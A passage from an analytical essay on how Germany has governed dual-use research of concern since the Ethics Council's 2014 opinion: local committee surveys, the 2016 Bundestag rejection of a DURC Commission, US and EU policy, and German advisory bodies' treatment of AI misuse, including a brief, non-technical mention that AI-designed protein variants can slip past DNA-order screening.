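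Suppose that the team with the H7N9 ferret project works at a university that has a committee but does not require consultation. If the team consults the committee, the members can use the Joint Committee's questions. These largely overlap with the Council's, and explicitly cover whether the same risks could arise from work that is already public and what harm might come from not doing the research. If the committee votes against the project, the team may still go ahead, as it could under the Council's scheme. However, failing to consult the committee would only go against a recommendation, whereas under the Council's scheme it would break the law.

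### 124 cases in eight years

By September 2024, the Joint Committee knew of at least 122 local committees or similar bodies, which advised more than 300 research institutions. Growth had slowed over the previous two years, and another 24 institutions were planning or discussing a committee. Universities of applied sciences have hardly any committees, although 15 in Bavaria share one. Companies are mostly outside the system. Of the 158 organisations that had named someone responsible for the subject, the only industrial body was an industry association. The Council's duty to consult, by contrast, would have applied to every company doing DURC.

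In four surveys, the committees reported at least 124 cases from 2016 to 2023. They advised outright against nine of them, about 7 per cent. The latest survey shows that these figures are incomplete.

| Survey for 2022 and 2023 | Number |
|---|---:|
| People responsible for security-relevant research at their institutions | 142 |
| Those who answered | 72 |
| Local committees at their institutions | 59 of 122 |
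| Committees that reported advising on a project | 11 |
| Projects they advised on | at least 30 |

Everything in the survey was voluntary. If the committees that did not answer had as many projects on average as those that did, the total would be about 62. But committees with nothing to report may have been less likely to reply, in which case it would be lower. Each respondent also had to recall two years of other people's confidential work, and many gave few details. They did not name the subject of 15 of the 30 reported projects. Of the rest, seven were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science.

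Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert write that the need for such advice is constantly growing. This may be true, but the number of reported cases has stayed at about 15 or 16 a year, with 94 in the six years to 2021 and 30 in the next two.

The committees approved at least seven of the 30 projects without conditions and eleven with conditions, and they advised against two entirely. Some of the conditions were the kind that the Council wanted its DURC Commission to impose. Researchers working on germs that might cause a pandemic had to bring risky results back to the committee before publishing. In some cases, committees advised researchers to publish only part of their results, not to create variants that nobody had described before, or to use a higher laboratory safety level than the state authority required. These conditions are the best evidence that local committees can review dangerous biology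 seriously.

Both outright negative votes concerned military ties. One project was in energy research (perhaps the one at Jülich), and its committee considered it plainly an arms collaboration. The other involved Chinese partners known to work with China's military. Committees also partly discouraged two other projects, one of them because of companies with close ties to the military. None of these reasons concerned a terrorist who might copy a published method. Much of the committees' other work is about export controls, data protection and universities' commitments to civilian research, so the 124 cases are not a count of DURC or anything close to it.

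A rough comparison with the Council's estimate of fewer than ten DURC projects a year is still possible. The committees that answered reported at least seven biology projects over two years, and at most 22 if all the unnamed ones were biology too. If the committees that did not answer saw as many, the total would be 7 to 22 a year, of which only some would meet the Council's definition. So the Council's estimate was probably about right for the projects that researchers bring to somebody's attention, but nobody knows how many dangerous projects never reach a committee.

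The Joint Committee's questionnaire covers projects that came before a committee, how the committee voted and why. It does not cover projects that researchers considered but decided not to submit, or whether researchers followed the advice they received. The answers therefore cannot show how many of the nine rejected projects, if any, went ahead.

### The organisations' case

The DFG and the Leopoldina think that additional laws can control the risks of research only to a limited extent, because methods keep changing and people can rarely predict results or their uses. Scientists can adapt their own rules more easily. This is a good argument against a list of forbidden experiments, and Vöneky made much the same one herself. It is weaker against the Council's scheme, since lawmakers can oblige researchers to consult a commission without predicting what the researchers will discover.

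The organisations' own rules have not changed especially fast either. They revised the 2014 recommendations after eight years. The Joint Committee published model statutes in 2016, and the DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung* contains an expanded version from December 2025. A parliament could probably amend a statute at that pace. Local committees handle individual projects faster, in one week to three months. The survey does not show whether a statutory commission would take longer, because it includes no comparison.

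Another argument is that researchers have the knowledge and experience to recognise risks, and a special responsibility because the constitution gives them so much freedom. Researchers do know more about their experiments than officials do, but they also need to know that they should look for possible misuse and that there is a committee to ask. Survey respondents rated the committee's visibility to members of their institution on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was below 50, and a quarter of the ratings were below 30. These ratings are guesses, but the respondents were responsible for the subject at their institutions, so they had little reason to make the system look worse than it was. Only 14 of the 72 knew of any teaching at their institution that covered the ethics of security-relevant research, and 24 reported training for staff.

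This makes it hard to say whether the recommendations have changed how researchers behave. Vöneky, who wanted a national code herself, admitted that there was no evidence that codes work. Salloch found only anecdotes about how committees were handling these cases in early 2018. The surveys since then mostly show how many institutions have adopted the system. The press release for the Joint Committee's 2022 report, distributed by the German science news service idw, says that the approach has proved itself, citing more than 120 institutions and organisations that have followed the recommendations and appointed committees or commissioners. That number doesn't show whether the committees prevent harm, and there is no count of harmful incidents to compare it with.

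Better evidence would not be very hard to collect. Someone could ask a random sample of biologists whether they have ever checked a project for possible misuse, and repeat the question a few years later. Outside experts could also review a sample of funded projects for any that should have gone to a committee. Under the recommendations, researchers are already supposed to document risks, so some records should exist.

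The organisations' third concern is freedom. Speaking about international cooperation in her New Year's address for 2025, the DFG's president, Katja Becker, said that reducing risk while preserving freedom can only come from "well-established, decentralised structures and processes of academic self-governance". The organisations defend the local committees in similar terms. The record partly supports her, since the committees rarely say no and researchers can ignore them when they do. But "only" is much too strong, because the central commission that the Council's majority wanted could not have forbidden anything either.

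Salloch is sceptical of appeals to freedom of research. She cites the philosopher Nicholas Evans, who argued that this freedom, as a good in itself, may not outweigh preventing mass deaths. Scientists can also often confirm each other's results without publishing every dangerous detail, which weakens the argument that freedom is useful because science needs openness. These points don't settle how much freedom a particular restriction takes away, but they mean the organisations have to show that a central commission would obstruct valuable research, not just that it would restrict researchers.

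Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert summarise a statement by the German Society for Virology on gain-of-function experiments, in which a germ acquires new properties. The society argued that these experiments matter in almost every area of virology and increase a germ's pandemic potential only in a few exceptional cases. It added that Germany already has far-reaching rules for them, which, unlike those in the United States, also cover private companies.

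The first part of this argument is a strong objection to any rule that treats all gain-of-function work as dangerous. It is also consistent with a special procedure for exceptional cases. The point about existing rules is a less convincing answer to the Council, since those rules deal mainly with accidents.

### Salloch's argument from the professions

Sabine Salloch, a medical ethicist at Greifswald, approached the question through the sociology of professions. A profession differs from other occupations partly because it has its own code of ethics and the right to supervise its members. Society grants it that right because outsiders lack the knowledge to judge the work. The arrangement has always partly served the members' own interests. Medieval guilds guaranteed a reliable supply of goods and services, but they also secured comfortable conditions and high incomes for their members. Salloch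 argues that neither the code nor self-supervision goes far enough to deal with dual-use research of concern (DURC).

Professional ethics, she says, is mostly about how members of a profession treat clients and society, and professions punish members who misbehave. With DURC, the harm would come mainly from outsiders, whom no scientific committee can discipline. This seems to be the weakest part of her argument. A committee can tell a virologist not to publish a method even if it can't discipline a terrorist, just as a pharmacist's professional duties can include keeping poisons locked away from thieves. The Council's own commission would have had no power over terrorists either.

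Her argument about expertise is stronger. The right to self-supervision covers what members of the profession are trained in, and biologists are not trained to assess terrorists or biological warfare. She saw no established connection between the committees and the security agencies, and doubted that agencies could easily share secret information with a university. Some later developments support her. The presidents of the DFG and the Leopoldina warn against overburdening the local committees with new tasks, and Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert question whether the committees can handle difficult geopolitical cases. They suggest that the committees might take a first look at such cases and then refer them to the relevant authorities. This suggestion nearly concedes her point, although it concerns cooperation with states such as China, which may be harder to assess than terrorism.

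Her remaining argument, about scientists' conflicts of interest, is much like the one Wilholt made at the hearing. Local review may make the problem worse, because members judge the projects of colleagues whose grants help fund their own university. At the 2024 meeting, committee members discussed whether shared committees such as the Bavarian one might have fewer such conflicts.

The conflict of interest is a good reason to suspect leniency, but the nine negative votes among 124 cases neither confirm nor refute it, because nobody knows how many projects deserved rejection. An unbiased committee would also reject few projects if researchers submitted mostly sensible ones or dropped the worst ones beforehand.

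Salloch mainly criticised the plan to give this work to existing research ethics committees. She cites the bioethicist David Resnik, who thought that such committees should concentrate on protecting research subjects and leave dual-use reviews to separate bodies. Most German institutions now rely on a specialised committee, which partly meets this objection, but it still applies to the just over a third that do not. The committees' application forms often still deal mainly with the welfare of test subjects, so they are of little help to researchers working with dangerous viruses.

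She wanted to keep self-governance but add legal regulation for high-risk research. She thought scientists should teach biosecurity and advise colleagues who see a danger in their own work, and that these measures might even be the most powerful ones. The Council had proposed roughly this combination, and a committee of colleagues would fit well into it.

### One commission or 122 committees

Vöneky argued for one central commission because there would be few cases, judging them would take security expertise, and the same standards should apply everywhere.

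The record supports the first of these quite well. With 124 reported cases and at least 122 committees, the average committee has reported about one case since 2016. Members can't learn much from that, and they may forget what they do learn. At some institutions the vice-president for research chairs the committee, so experience can be lost when someone new takes the post. Committees also lack staff and are often hard to find online. The average is a little misleading, however, because 11 committees handled all 30 projects in the latest survey. That is nearly three each in two years, so a few committees are getting some practice. Even with only seven DURC projects a year, members of a central commission would see more in one term than most local committees would see in decades.

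Security expertise would also be easier to provide in one place. The government could give a dozen commissioners access to secret information, but hardly the members of more than a hundred committees. The Joint Committee has some of this expertise, since the president of the Robert Koch Institute belongs to it, but it does not hear cases. Local committees can ask it for advice, which may be enough if they know when they need it. Many apparently feel they need more. *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research for committees for ethics*, written for these committees, notes that people regularly request more guidance on DURC.

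Vöneky's reasons do not answer some arguments for local committees. These committees have dealt with engineering, computer science, psychology and other subjects, and no small commission could be expert in all of them. A local committee can talk to a researcher before the plans are fixed. It also knows the institution's rules and can check whether the researcher followed the committee's conditions, though the surveys do not record how often this happens. These advantages matter most in ordinary cases, such as a doubtful partner or an unclear contract, and less for a virus that could start a pandemic, where most of the people at risk live outside the university and a mistake would be irreversible.

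The Joint Committee has deliberately not set uniform standards. It offers questions but no "red lines", and wants every decision to depend on the case and on local conditions. At least 30 institutions use their own checklists or questions. Darmstadt's checklist covers whether a project is compatible with the university's commitment to civilian research, while Freiburg's covers misuse and unintended consequences, including what partners might do. A military project could therefore be rejected at one university and approved at another. Such differences are defensible when a university is deciding what kind of institution it wants to be, but much harder to defend for an epidemic virus, which would be equally dangerous wherever someone made it.

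Committees with different rules might still reach the same decisions about such a virus. The published cases are too vague to compare, partly because the work is confidential. But some members of the Joint Committee have already tested its questions in a simulated consultation, and they could send the same invented flu project to twenty local committees. If half approved it and half advised against it, Vöneky would have strong evidence for a central commission. If nearly all gave the same advice, the organisations could reasonably claim that Germany does not need a central commission to ensure uniform standards.

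## What parliament and government did with the recommendations

When the Bundestag debated a motion for a DURC Commission in October 2015, the research organisations' Joint Committee had already been working for more than six months. Members of parliament could therefore leave oversight of dangerous research to the scientists without seeming to ignore it, and the majority did so. Germany still has no law requiring anyone to check such research for possible misuse before it begins.

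### Twenty months without a position

The German Ethics Council sent its opinion to the Bundestag on 28 April 2014 and presented it to the research and health ministers nine days later. The Council's account of the presentation in its *Jahresbericht 2014* (2015) includes a photograph of both ministers but quotes neither. The government seems to have avoided committing itself. In January 2016, twenty months after the government received the opinion it had requested, the Greens complained that it had still not taken a position on the Commission, according to the Bundestag's *Biosicherheit bei Hochrisikoforschung in den Lebenswissenschaften stärken* (2016), a committee report published as paper 18/8698.

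The Council spent much of 2014 promoting the opinion. Vöneky presented it to scientists in Boston worried about potential pandemic pathogens, and to diplomats at a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva. Some German scientists feared new bureaucratic hurdles. The Council replied that the DURC Commission could avoid these by working within existing structures, such as the Robert Koch Institute. The Council reported that at a conference in Hannover that December, even most of the virologists were coming to accept such a commission in Germany or Europe, though they still disagreed about its legal basis and its relation to the Central Committee on Biological Safety. This is the Council's own account of a meeting where Vöneky spoke, so it may be somewhat optimistic, but it suggests that virologists were less hostile than their organisations' preference for self-governance implies.

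Campaigners also supported the opinion. In *Mehr Biosecurity!*, Potthof recalled that his group and another, Testbiotech, had written to Chancellor Angela Merkel in March 2012, a few months before the government commissioned the opinion. They had wanted the altered flu viruses destroyed and similar work in Germany stopped. The Council recommended neither, but Potthof was satisfied overall and urged politicians to act soon. He warned them not to use the need for international rules as an excuse for doing nothing at home.

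The Greens, then in opposition, introduced a motion on 30 September 2015 through Kai Gehring, Harald Ebner, Kordula Schulz-Asche and other members of their parliamentary group. They asked the government to draft a law that would define DURC, set up a central commission and require researchers to consult it, with an evaluation after four years. The motion also covered the national code, the funding rule and an international treaty. It followed the Council's majority closely but left out the recommendation on teaching and awareness, which was probably the least controversial of the five.

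### Catenhusen's evidence

The Bundestag referred the motion to its committee on education, research and technology assessment, which held a public discussion on scientific responsibility on 4 November 2015. Seven experts took part, including the president of the Leopoldina, the vice-president of the Robert Koch Institute and the heads of two institutes that study viruses. Wolf-Michael Catenhusen, a former state secretary and the Ethics Council's deputy chair, argued for a commission established by law.

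Catenhusen's *Stellungnahme* (2015) mostly restated the Council's proposals. He also called for German initiatives to get countries to implement the Biological Weapons Convention at national level.

His most pointed claim was that the cross-disciplinary committees proposed by the DFG and others were incapable of giving verdicts in this field. He offered no evidence, and little was available because most of the committees did not exist yet. Few local committees see enough cases to gain much experience, but some have since imposed sensible conditions on work with germs that could cause a pandemic.

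Catenhusen also repeated Vöneky's argument that limits on research must get their democratic legitimacy from parliament. He used it to support the code of conduct, but it is a much better argument for the law, since universities and scientific societies, rather than parliament, would have written the code.

His paper did not mention the funding rule. This was a serious omission, because the majority's scheme relied on funders to give the Commission's votes some force. Anyone who knew the scheme only from his paper could reasonably have wondered why a researcher would obey a negative vote.

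### The vote of January 2016

The committee voted on 13 January 2016. Only the Greens supported the motion.

| Party | Vote | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | For | Voluntary commitments are not enough in difficult cases |
| CDU/CSU | Against | Self-governance is sufficient, and a law could restrict freedom of research |
| SPD | Against | Self-governance deserves a trial, and the rules should cover all sciences |
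| The Left | Abstained | The motion neglects training and researchers' own responsibility |

The CDU/CSU, the larger of the two governing groups, agreed with the aim of the motion but wanted parliament to regulate as little as possible. It thought a law could hardly cover every possible use and misuse of research while science kept changing. Like the research organisations' similar argument, this is a stronger objection to a list of bans than to a duty to consult. The CDU/CSU also doubted that commissioners would judge security risks better than colleagues working directly on the research. That doubt is plausible when the question is about biology, but less so when it is about terrorism.

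The CDU/CSU relied on every research institution having its own ethics committee by 2017, which did not happen. *Zu Entwicklungen in der Biosicherheitspolitik seit 2014*, a September 2021 briefing by parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), put the number of committees and commissioners at just under 90. Germany had 108 universities and many other research institutions. Since 2017, the Joint Committee had listed the University of Hamburg as setting up a committee, but the university still had none.

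The SPD, the other governing party, was less certain. It wanted to see whether self-governance worked, asked the government for a progress report the following year, and was willing to discuss the Commission again after that. It objected to a law covering only the life sciences, arguing that the difficult part of an anthrax attack had been spreading the germs, a problem of physics and engineering. This is a fair point about scope, but a parliament can start with the most dangerous biology and add other fields later.

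The SPD also correctly pointed out that the state could withhold only public money, so privately funded projects would be unaffected. But this is an argument for requiring approval, as some Council members had wanted, rather than for having no commission. Using Ebola as another example, the SPD argued that if someone had decided five years earlier that research on the virus was too open to misuse, doctors would have lacked knowledge for which everyone was grateful after the epidemic. But the Commission would have had to weigh such benefits, and researchers could legally have ignored its advice.

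The Greens, too, made a weak argument. They claimed that a negative vote would bind researchers indirectly by shifting the risk of liability onto them, while a positive vote would relieve them of it. A court might well hold a negative vote against a laboratory after an accident. But German law usually doesn't make researchers liable when others misuse their results, so there would be little liability to shift in the cases the Council had designed the Commission for.

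The SPD and the Left complained that the motion ignored training. The SPD argued that a duty to consult would not help much if researchers didn't recognise the danger in their own work. The Greens could have met this objection by copying one more recommendation from the opinion. That probably wouldn't have changed the result, because the governing parties had a large majority.

At the same meeting the government finally explained its view, conceding that the research organisations' code could counter misuse, especially by terrorists, only to a limited extent. It still preferred self-governance, and claimed that the local committees, the Joint Committee and temporary expert groups would serve the purpose of a DURC Commission. These bodies could give similar advice, but no law required anyone to ask for it.

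The Leopoldina was due to make its first assessment of the new system around the turn of 2017 to 2018, and the government promised to judge then whether a law was needed. The full Bundestag followed the committee and rejected the motion. If the government carried out this review, it did not lead to a law. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages found in 2021 that German biosecurity policy had developed without any new regulation since 2014.

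### The law in 2026

The most recent official account is the Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (paper 21/7148, 10 June 2026). Harald König wrote it with Arnold Sauter for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advises the Bundestag on science and technology. The previous parliament's defence committee prompted the study, which is mainly about biological weapons and AI but includes a survey of German law.

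Like the Council in 2014, König found that German statutes cover research that could be misused only indirectly, through rules meant mainly to prevent accidents. For DURC specifically, he found only non-binding codes and recommendations, and no statute that requires a review for misuse before the work starts. He states in a footnote that the legislature did not implement the Council's recommendations. He cites the 2021 briefing for this, but his own survey includes regulations amended as late as May 2026, and the legal position had not changed.

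Some German states go slightly further in their own university laws. Those of Bremen, Hesse and Thuringia expressly call for responsible handling of security-relevant research, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Gesetzliche Regelungen zur Forschung mit Humanpathogenen und gentechnisch veränderten Organismen* (2021). This is still weaker than a duty to let someone else examine a project.

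König also writes that companies making synthetic DNA to order have no general legal duty to check what their customers want it for or whether the sequence is dangerous. Export rules effectively require such checks for orders that go abroad, so the gap is largest for domestic sales.

Denmark and Israel both passed laws on dual-use research in 2008. The Danish act treats research that could be used directly to develop biological weapons as controlled material, for which companies need a licence, and it applies to both public and private institutions. Israel's law provides for institutional committees to oversee dual-use research, but König reports that the state comptroller found the law had largely not been put into practice. A statute alone would therefore not have guaranteed that Germany's scheme worked.

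### The fate of the five recommendations

In this table, "partly adopted" means that somebody did something similar to what the Council wanted, whether or not the opinion was the reason.

| Recommendation | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching and awareness | Partly adopted | Some institutions train their staff, but few degree courses cover biosecurity |
| National code of conduct | Partly adopted | The DFG and the Leopoldina issued joint recommendations, but institutions set their own rules |
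| Conditions for funding | Partly adopted | Funders ask applicants to consider misuse, but there is no DURC Commission whose vote they could require |
| Legal definition, Commission and duty to consult | Not adopted | The Bundestag rejected the motion, and the law had not changed by June 2026 |
| Common rules abroad | Partly adopted | The WHO has issued guidance, but there is no binding agreement on DURC |

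The recommendation on teaching barely counts as partly adopted. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages found no broad provision for biosecurity in training regulations. A research group on biological weapons at the University of Hamburg told them that an attempt to put dual use into biology curricula had failed, and that only Hamburg had added a lecture on it. The group had also surveyed laboratories at the second-highest safety level, where researchers uniformly assumed that their work had no relevance to biosecurity. Some of them were surely right, but if all of them assume this, a system that depends on researchers to report their own projects will probably miss some relevant ones.

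The code is harder to classify, but "partly adopted" seems fair. According to the research service, nobody had drawn up a uniform national code by 2021. The government, however, had told the committee that the joint recommendations included one, and the Council had called the recommendations a first step towards it. The recommendations reach hundreds of institutions, but most companies remain outside the system, and the Council had wanted private research institutes to adopt the code too.

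The government told the committee in 2016 that it would award life-science grants in line with the organisations' procedure, and that its calls for proposals already asked applicants to follow that procedure. The Council had wanted grants to require a formal commitment to the code and to be refused after a negative vote. Asking applicants to think about misuse is useful, but it is a much weaker condition.

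Germany has spent a good deal on biosecurity abroad without doing quite what the Council asked. The Foreign Office's biosecurity programme paid out more than 45 million euros between 2013 and 2019, and helps partner countries detect diseases and handle dangerous germs safely. It began before the opinion, and common rules for DURC are not its main purpose. The WHO's 2022 guidance is closer to the recommendation. Zhang (2026), in *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, describes it as voluntary and as covering DURC screening. The Council had suggested a non-binding WHO declaration as a possible first step, but it is unclear whether Germany had much to do with the 2022 guidance.

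### Washington and Brussels

The Greens had cited the United States as a model, but American policy has since shown a weakness of controlling research through funding. In 2024 the Biden administration published a new policy on DURC and potential pandemic germs, to take effect in May 2025. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, initially for four months, and told the White House science office to revise the policy. The order also provides for a public database in which institutions that receive federal money would report their gain-of-function research, including work without federal funding.

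The order superseded the 2024 policy before it could take effect. Zhang reports that the government was still working on a replacement on 28 July 2026. A separate law continues to regulate the possession of listed germs and toxins. A president can thus stop funding for a whole field in a day and leave researchers waiting more than a year for new rules. The statute that the German Council wanted would have been slower to pass and harder to suspend than a presidential order.

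The European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act on 16 December 2025. According to König's Bundestag report, the act would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen ordered sequences and check that anyone ordering a sequence of concern has a legitimate reason. It was still a draft when he completed the report. It would make mandatory roughly what Peer Stähler's industry was doing voluntarily in 2013, and would close the German gap for domestic orders. König notes that many suppliers worldwide either do not screen orders or do not make clear whether they do.

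The proposed screening would make it harder for an outsider to obtain a dangerous virus from its published sequence. It would do much less about a laboratory that already has the virus and wants to make it more contagious, and it would not require anyone to consider whether the results should be published. Germany could have strict controls on buying DNA and still have no commission to review research like the ferret experiments.

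### Why there was no law

The committee report records the parties' reasons for their votes. The majority thought self-governance was sufficient or deserved a trial, and preferred rules for all sciences. The CDU/CSU also feared for freedom of research. Salloch described the Council's proposal and the organisations' as partly competing. The governing parties took the organisations' recommendations as a reason not to have a commission, although the Council had regarded them as a first step to which parliament could add one.

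The best documented explanation for the lack of a law is the research organisations' influence. They published an alternative seven weeks after the Council presented its opinion, and both governing parties and the government cited it. This doesn't mean that scientists blocked the law. If the Council's account of the Hannover conference is right, many virologists would have accepted a commission. The organisations may simply have acted faster than parliament, and their alternative needed no legislation.

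Lawyers' objections probably mattered less. The research service found in 2021 that most legal scholars who had written on the subject opposed more regulation, such as bans on particular fields of research. One of them was Constantin Teetzmann, who had prepared a legal report for the Council. He later acknowledged that codes are unreliable, partly because researchers cannot count on their competitors to follow them, but concluded that the state was entitled to take no further measures. Much of this literature is about bans, but the Council's majority had proposed a duty to consult.

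The small number of cases may also have played a part, but this is an inference. In the committee, it was the Greens who cited the estimate of about ten a year, to support their motion. Vöneky had told the Gen-ethisches Netzwerk that the Council consulted the DFG before making the estimate. A commission with so few cases would be cheap, which is a reason to set one up, but it would also affect so few people that hardly any voter would notice its absence.

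Nobody in the committee gave the lack of a German attack or accident as a reason either. A scandal would not necessarily have led to a law, because events can also work against one, as the SPD's use of Ebola shows. The COVID-19 pandemic brought arguments about dangerous virus research to a wide public, and in 2021 somebody in the Bundestag asked the research service what had become of the Council's recommendations, but there was still no law afterwards. Denmark had legislated four years before the bird-flu papers appeared, so a parliament can act without that particular kind of shock.

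The Council needed a government or parliamentary majority to adopt its recommendations, but its lack of power does not explain why neither did. Only an opposition party, the Greens, took them up. Governing parties in the Bundestag routinely vote down opposition motions, so the 2016 vote may partly reflect who moved the motion. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Greens were in government from December 2021 to May 2025 and no DURC law followed. They had coalition partners to persuade and a war in Europe to deal with. Most likely, the Commission was by then not a high priority even for the party that had once proposed it.

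## What German advisory bodies have done about AI misuse and catastrophe

Germany never set up a DURC Commission, but some of its advisory bodies have since applied the idea of dual-use research to AI, including the research organisations' Joint Committee in 2024 and parliament's Office of Technology Assessment in 2026. Both focused on people who might use AI to do harm. They said much less about loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm that nobody intended by acting outside what its developers or users authorised.

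### The Joint Committee adds generative AI

DFG and Leopoldina's *Security-relevant research in times of geopolitical polarisation* (2024), a press release on the Joint Committee's fifth report, begins by naming pathogens and generative AI together as research that people could also use for harm. By then the Committee included Ulrike von Luxburg of Tübingen, a specialist in machine learning theory, and planned to hold events on generative AI.

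In the report itself, Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert worry that AI could let people carry out malicious plans with less effort and more precision. In one of their examples, US military researchers found that a suitably trained ChatGPT could plan the deployment of forces in simulated battles quickly, and better than software written for the purpose. This is an odd example of misuse, since planning battles is part of an army's job. It fits only if one thinks, as some German universities do, that civilian research should never help the military.

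Their best example is from chemistry. Drug developers use AI software to predict whether a possible medicine would be toxic, and in 2022 researchers showed that such software could just as easily look for poisons. Within a few hours it identified thousands of highly toxic and mostly unknown substances that might serve as weapons. The list was still a long way from a weapon, because somebody would have to make most of these substances and test whether they were stable and how they acted in the body.

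Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert also expect language models and programs that predict or design proteins to become more useful for developing biological weapons. They report a common objection that scientists have already described enough dangerous agents without AI. This is a fair answer to fears about new agents, though new ones would be harder to detect and treat, but it does little to address the concern that a chatbot might help someone who could not make use of the existing literature. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert think the benefits for research still clearly exceed the risks of misuse. They may be right, but they estimate neither the benefits nor the risks, and large benefits would not show that safeguards are unnecessary.

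Some members of the Joint Committee tested its questions in a simulated consultation on the study of toxic molecules. The study was a good choice because the software had a peaceful medical purpose, and a committee that looked only at that would have had little reason to worry. The Ethics Council's duty to consult would probably not have covered the study, which was computer work on chemicals, although the researchers could have reported it under the code of conduct.

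### Misuse by third parties

The Joint Committee's questions are much less useful for loss of control. Suppose a university team wants to build an AI system that repairs faults in computer networks without supervision. A local committee that follows the questions will consider how likely other people are to misuse the results, how much damage an intentional attack could do, and whether countermeasures exist. None of the questions is about what the system might do by itself. If the members noticed this problem themselves, they could still discuss it, since they also have to weigh the project's benefits and risks more generally.

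This omission made sense for biology, because laboratory safety laws already covered accidents and the Joint Committee could concentrate on misuse. Loss of control of AI is more like an accident than misuse, because nobody intends the harm. A committee that treats AI the way the Joint Committee treats pathogens will therefore leave out loss of control, and the risk will go unaddressed unless another body deals with it.

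Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert write that the Joint Committee will discuss whether to revise its questions and its definition of research of concern. It could easily add a question about unintended behaviour, but the main reason for the revision is geopolitical. Advice from three outside experts in 2023 led the Committee to pay more attention to risky international cooperation. AI often comes up in the report as a technology that Europe should protect. The European Commission, for example, put it among the four technologies with the most immediate risk that sensitive knowledge will leak abroad. This concern does not necessarily lead to caution about AI itself, since someone who wants to keep German AI research away from China may also want it to advance faster.

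In January 2024 the Joint Committee held a film evening in Berlin on which technology might become the next nuclear bomb. After a showing of *Oppenheimer*, a historian of science, a chemist and the president of the Robert Koch Institute discussed the responsibility of scientists. In the published account, their examples of research of concern are from chemistry and work on pathogens, and none involve AI. One evening is weak evidence, especially as nobody on the panel was a computer scientist, but it would have been a natural occasion to discuss AI.

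The Leopoldina has supported a broader warning as one of the national academies of the G7 countries. The G7 Science Academies' *Advanced Technologies and Data Security* (2025) cites an international scientific report on AI safety for the view that AI has potentially serious risks as well as benefits. The cited report discusses loss of control, but the academies were writing mainly about data and the systems that process it, so the citation is little evidence that the Leopoldina has taken up catastrophic risk.

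### AI projects before the local committees

Local committees do see AI projects. At the September 2024 meeting where Heinrichs described the Jülich case, Christoph Rehmann-Sutter presented a project from the University of Lübeck. Researchers wanted to use AI to analyse helicopter pictures so that rescuers could find people in distress. The committee advised them because others could misuse the results, presumably to locate people against their will.

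Bernd Eylert, from the technical university in Wildau, spoke about a medical project that used AI to analyse patients' genetic data. He worried about gaps in data protection law and stressed that patients had to give comprehensive consent. Karsten Weber reported that the shared committee of the Bavarian universities of applied sciences had at first dealt mainly with health and care. It now gets more and more engineering projects on automated driving, digitalisation and AI.

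The number of such cases is hard to determine because the latest survey sorts projects by discipline and many respondents left the subject blank. The Lübeck project, for example, might well count as engineering.

None of the AI cases described at the meeting could plausibly have killed large numbers of people. They concerned surveillance, privacy and consent, which are familiar topics in AI ethics. This may reflect the kind of research German universities do, since companies build most of the largest AI models. The local committees therefore have less visible experience with catastrophic risk from AI than from germs.

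Some universities are preparing people better than others. The ethics form of the University of Hamburg's informatics department covers military use and other misuse as well as data protection. In the summer of 2024 the University of Potsdam offered a course on AI and the responsibility of science, in which students spent several sessions preparing and holding a debate on DURC. Such a course could help researchers recognise dangers, which they must do before they can report them.

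### The Ethics Council on humans and machines

In October 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then President of the Bundestag, asked the Ethics Council to examine the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines. The Council published its opinion, *Mensch und Maschine* ("Humans and Machines"), in March 2023. Its main concern was whether people gain or lose the ability to act for themselves when they hand tasks to machines. It applied this question to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. The broad request and the choice of fields both led the Council towards everyday uses of AI, such as software that assesses pupils, which raises ethical problems but does not risk mass death. The Council's statute would have allowed it to add weapons research as a fifth field.

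Silja Vöneky, who led the drafting in 2014, has linked the two subjects in her academic work. She has written about human rights and the legitimate governance of existential and global catastrophic risks. She was already concerned with legitimacy in 2014, when she argued that scientists should not be the only ones to define the limits of research. She also co-edited *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which includes a chapter in which she and the mathematician Thorsten Schmidt propose requiring companies to pay a financial guarantee before they market high-risk AI products.

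Unlike the 2014 scheme, a guarantee would give companies a financial reason to reduce risks that officials have not noticed. But the amount is hard to set when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. No company could afford an adequate guarantee against a large enough catastrophe, which might also leave nobody to compensate.

### Parliament's report on AI and biological weapons

König's Bundestag report of June 2026 covers catastrophic misuse of AI in much more detail. He considered three ways AI could help an attacker.

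| Use of AI | Reason for concern | Main limit at present |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that explain biology | They match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge | In the first large laboratory trial, novices with chatbots did no better than novices with ordinary internet tools |
| Programs that design proteins | Altered versions of known proteins can get past standard checks on DNA orders | Versions from open-source programs, especially of larger proteins, seem to lose their function |
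| Automated laboratories | Customers can already have some experiments done over the internet | Customers still need specialist knowledge, and fully autonomous laboratories are expensive to develop |

Automated laboratories weaken the Ethics Council's argument about tacit knowledge, because a person who can pay for a robot to do the lab work needs less practical skill. König does not think this has removed the obstacle, since a customer still has to know what to order and how. He warns that better AI planning could reduce the need for that knowledge too.

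König doubts that AI can predictably make a virus more contagious, and thinks that designing an entirely new one is out of reach for now. The main reason is a lack of good data linking viral genes to properties such as contagiousness. The results of experiments like those on ferrets could therefore be dangerous even if no attacker could copy the method, because they might help somebody train a better model. He suggests considering controlled access to such data and to the most capable biological design programs, but only after carefully weighing the benefits against the harm to medical research.

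He considers it still fairly unlikely that people with little or no training could complete a project as complex as making a pandemic virus. He says nobody can reliably predict whether this will change, and that the state should consider further precautions now because the effects could be extreme. His position is close to the weak version of the precautionary principle that the Council adopted in 2014. His evidence is better than the Council's, although he notes that most of the studies have not been peer reviewed and that researchers often keep their tasks and data secret.

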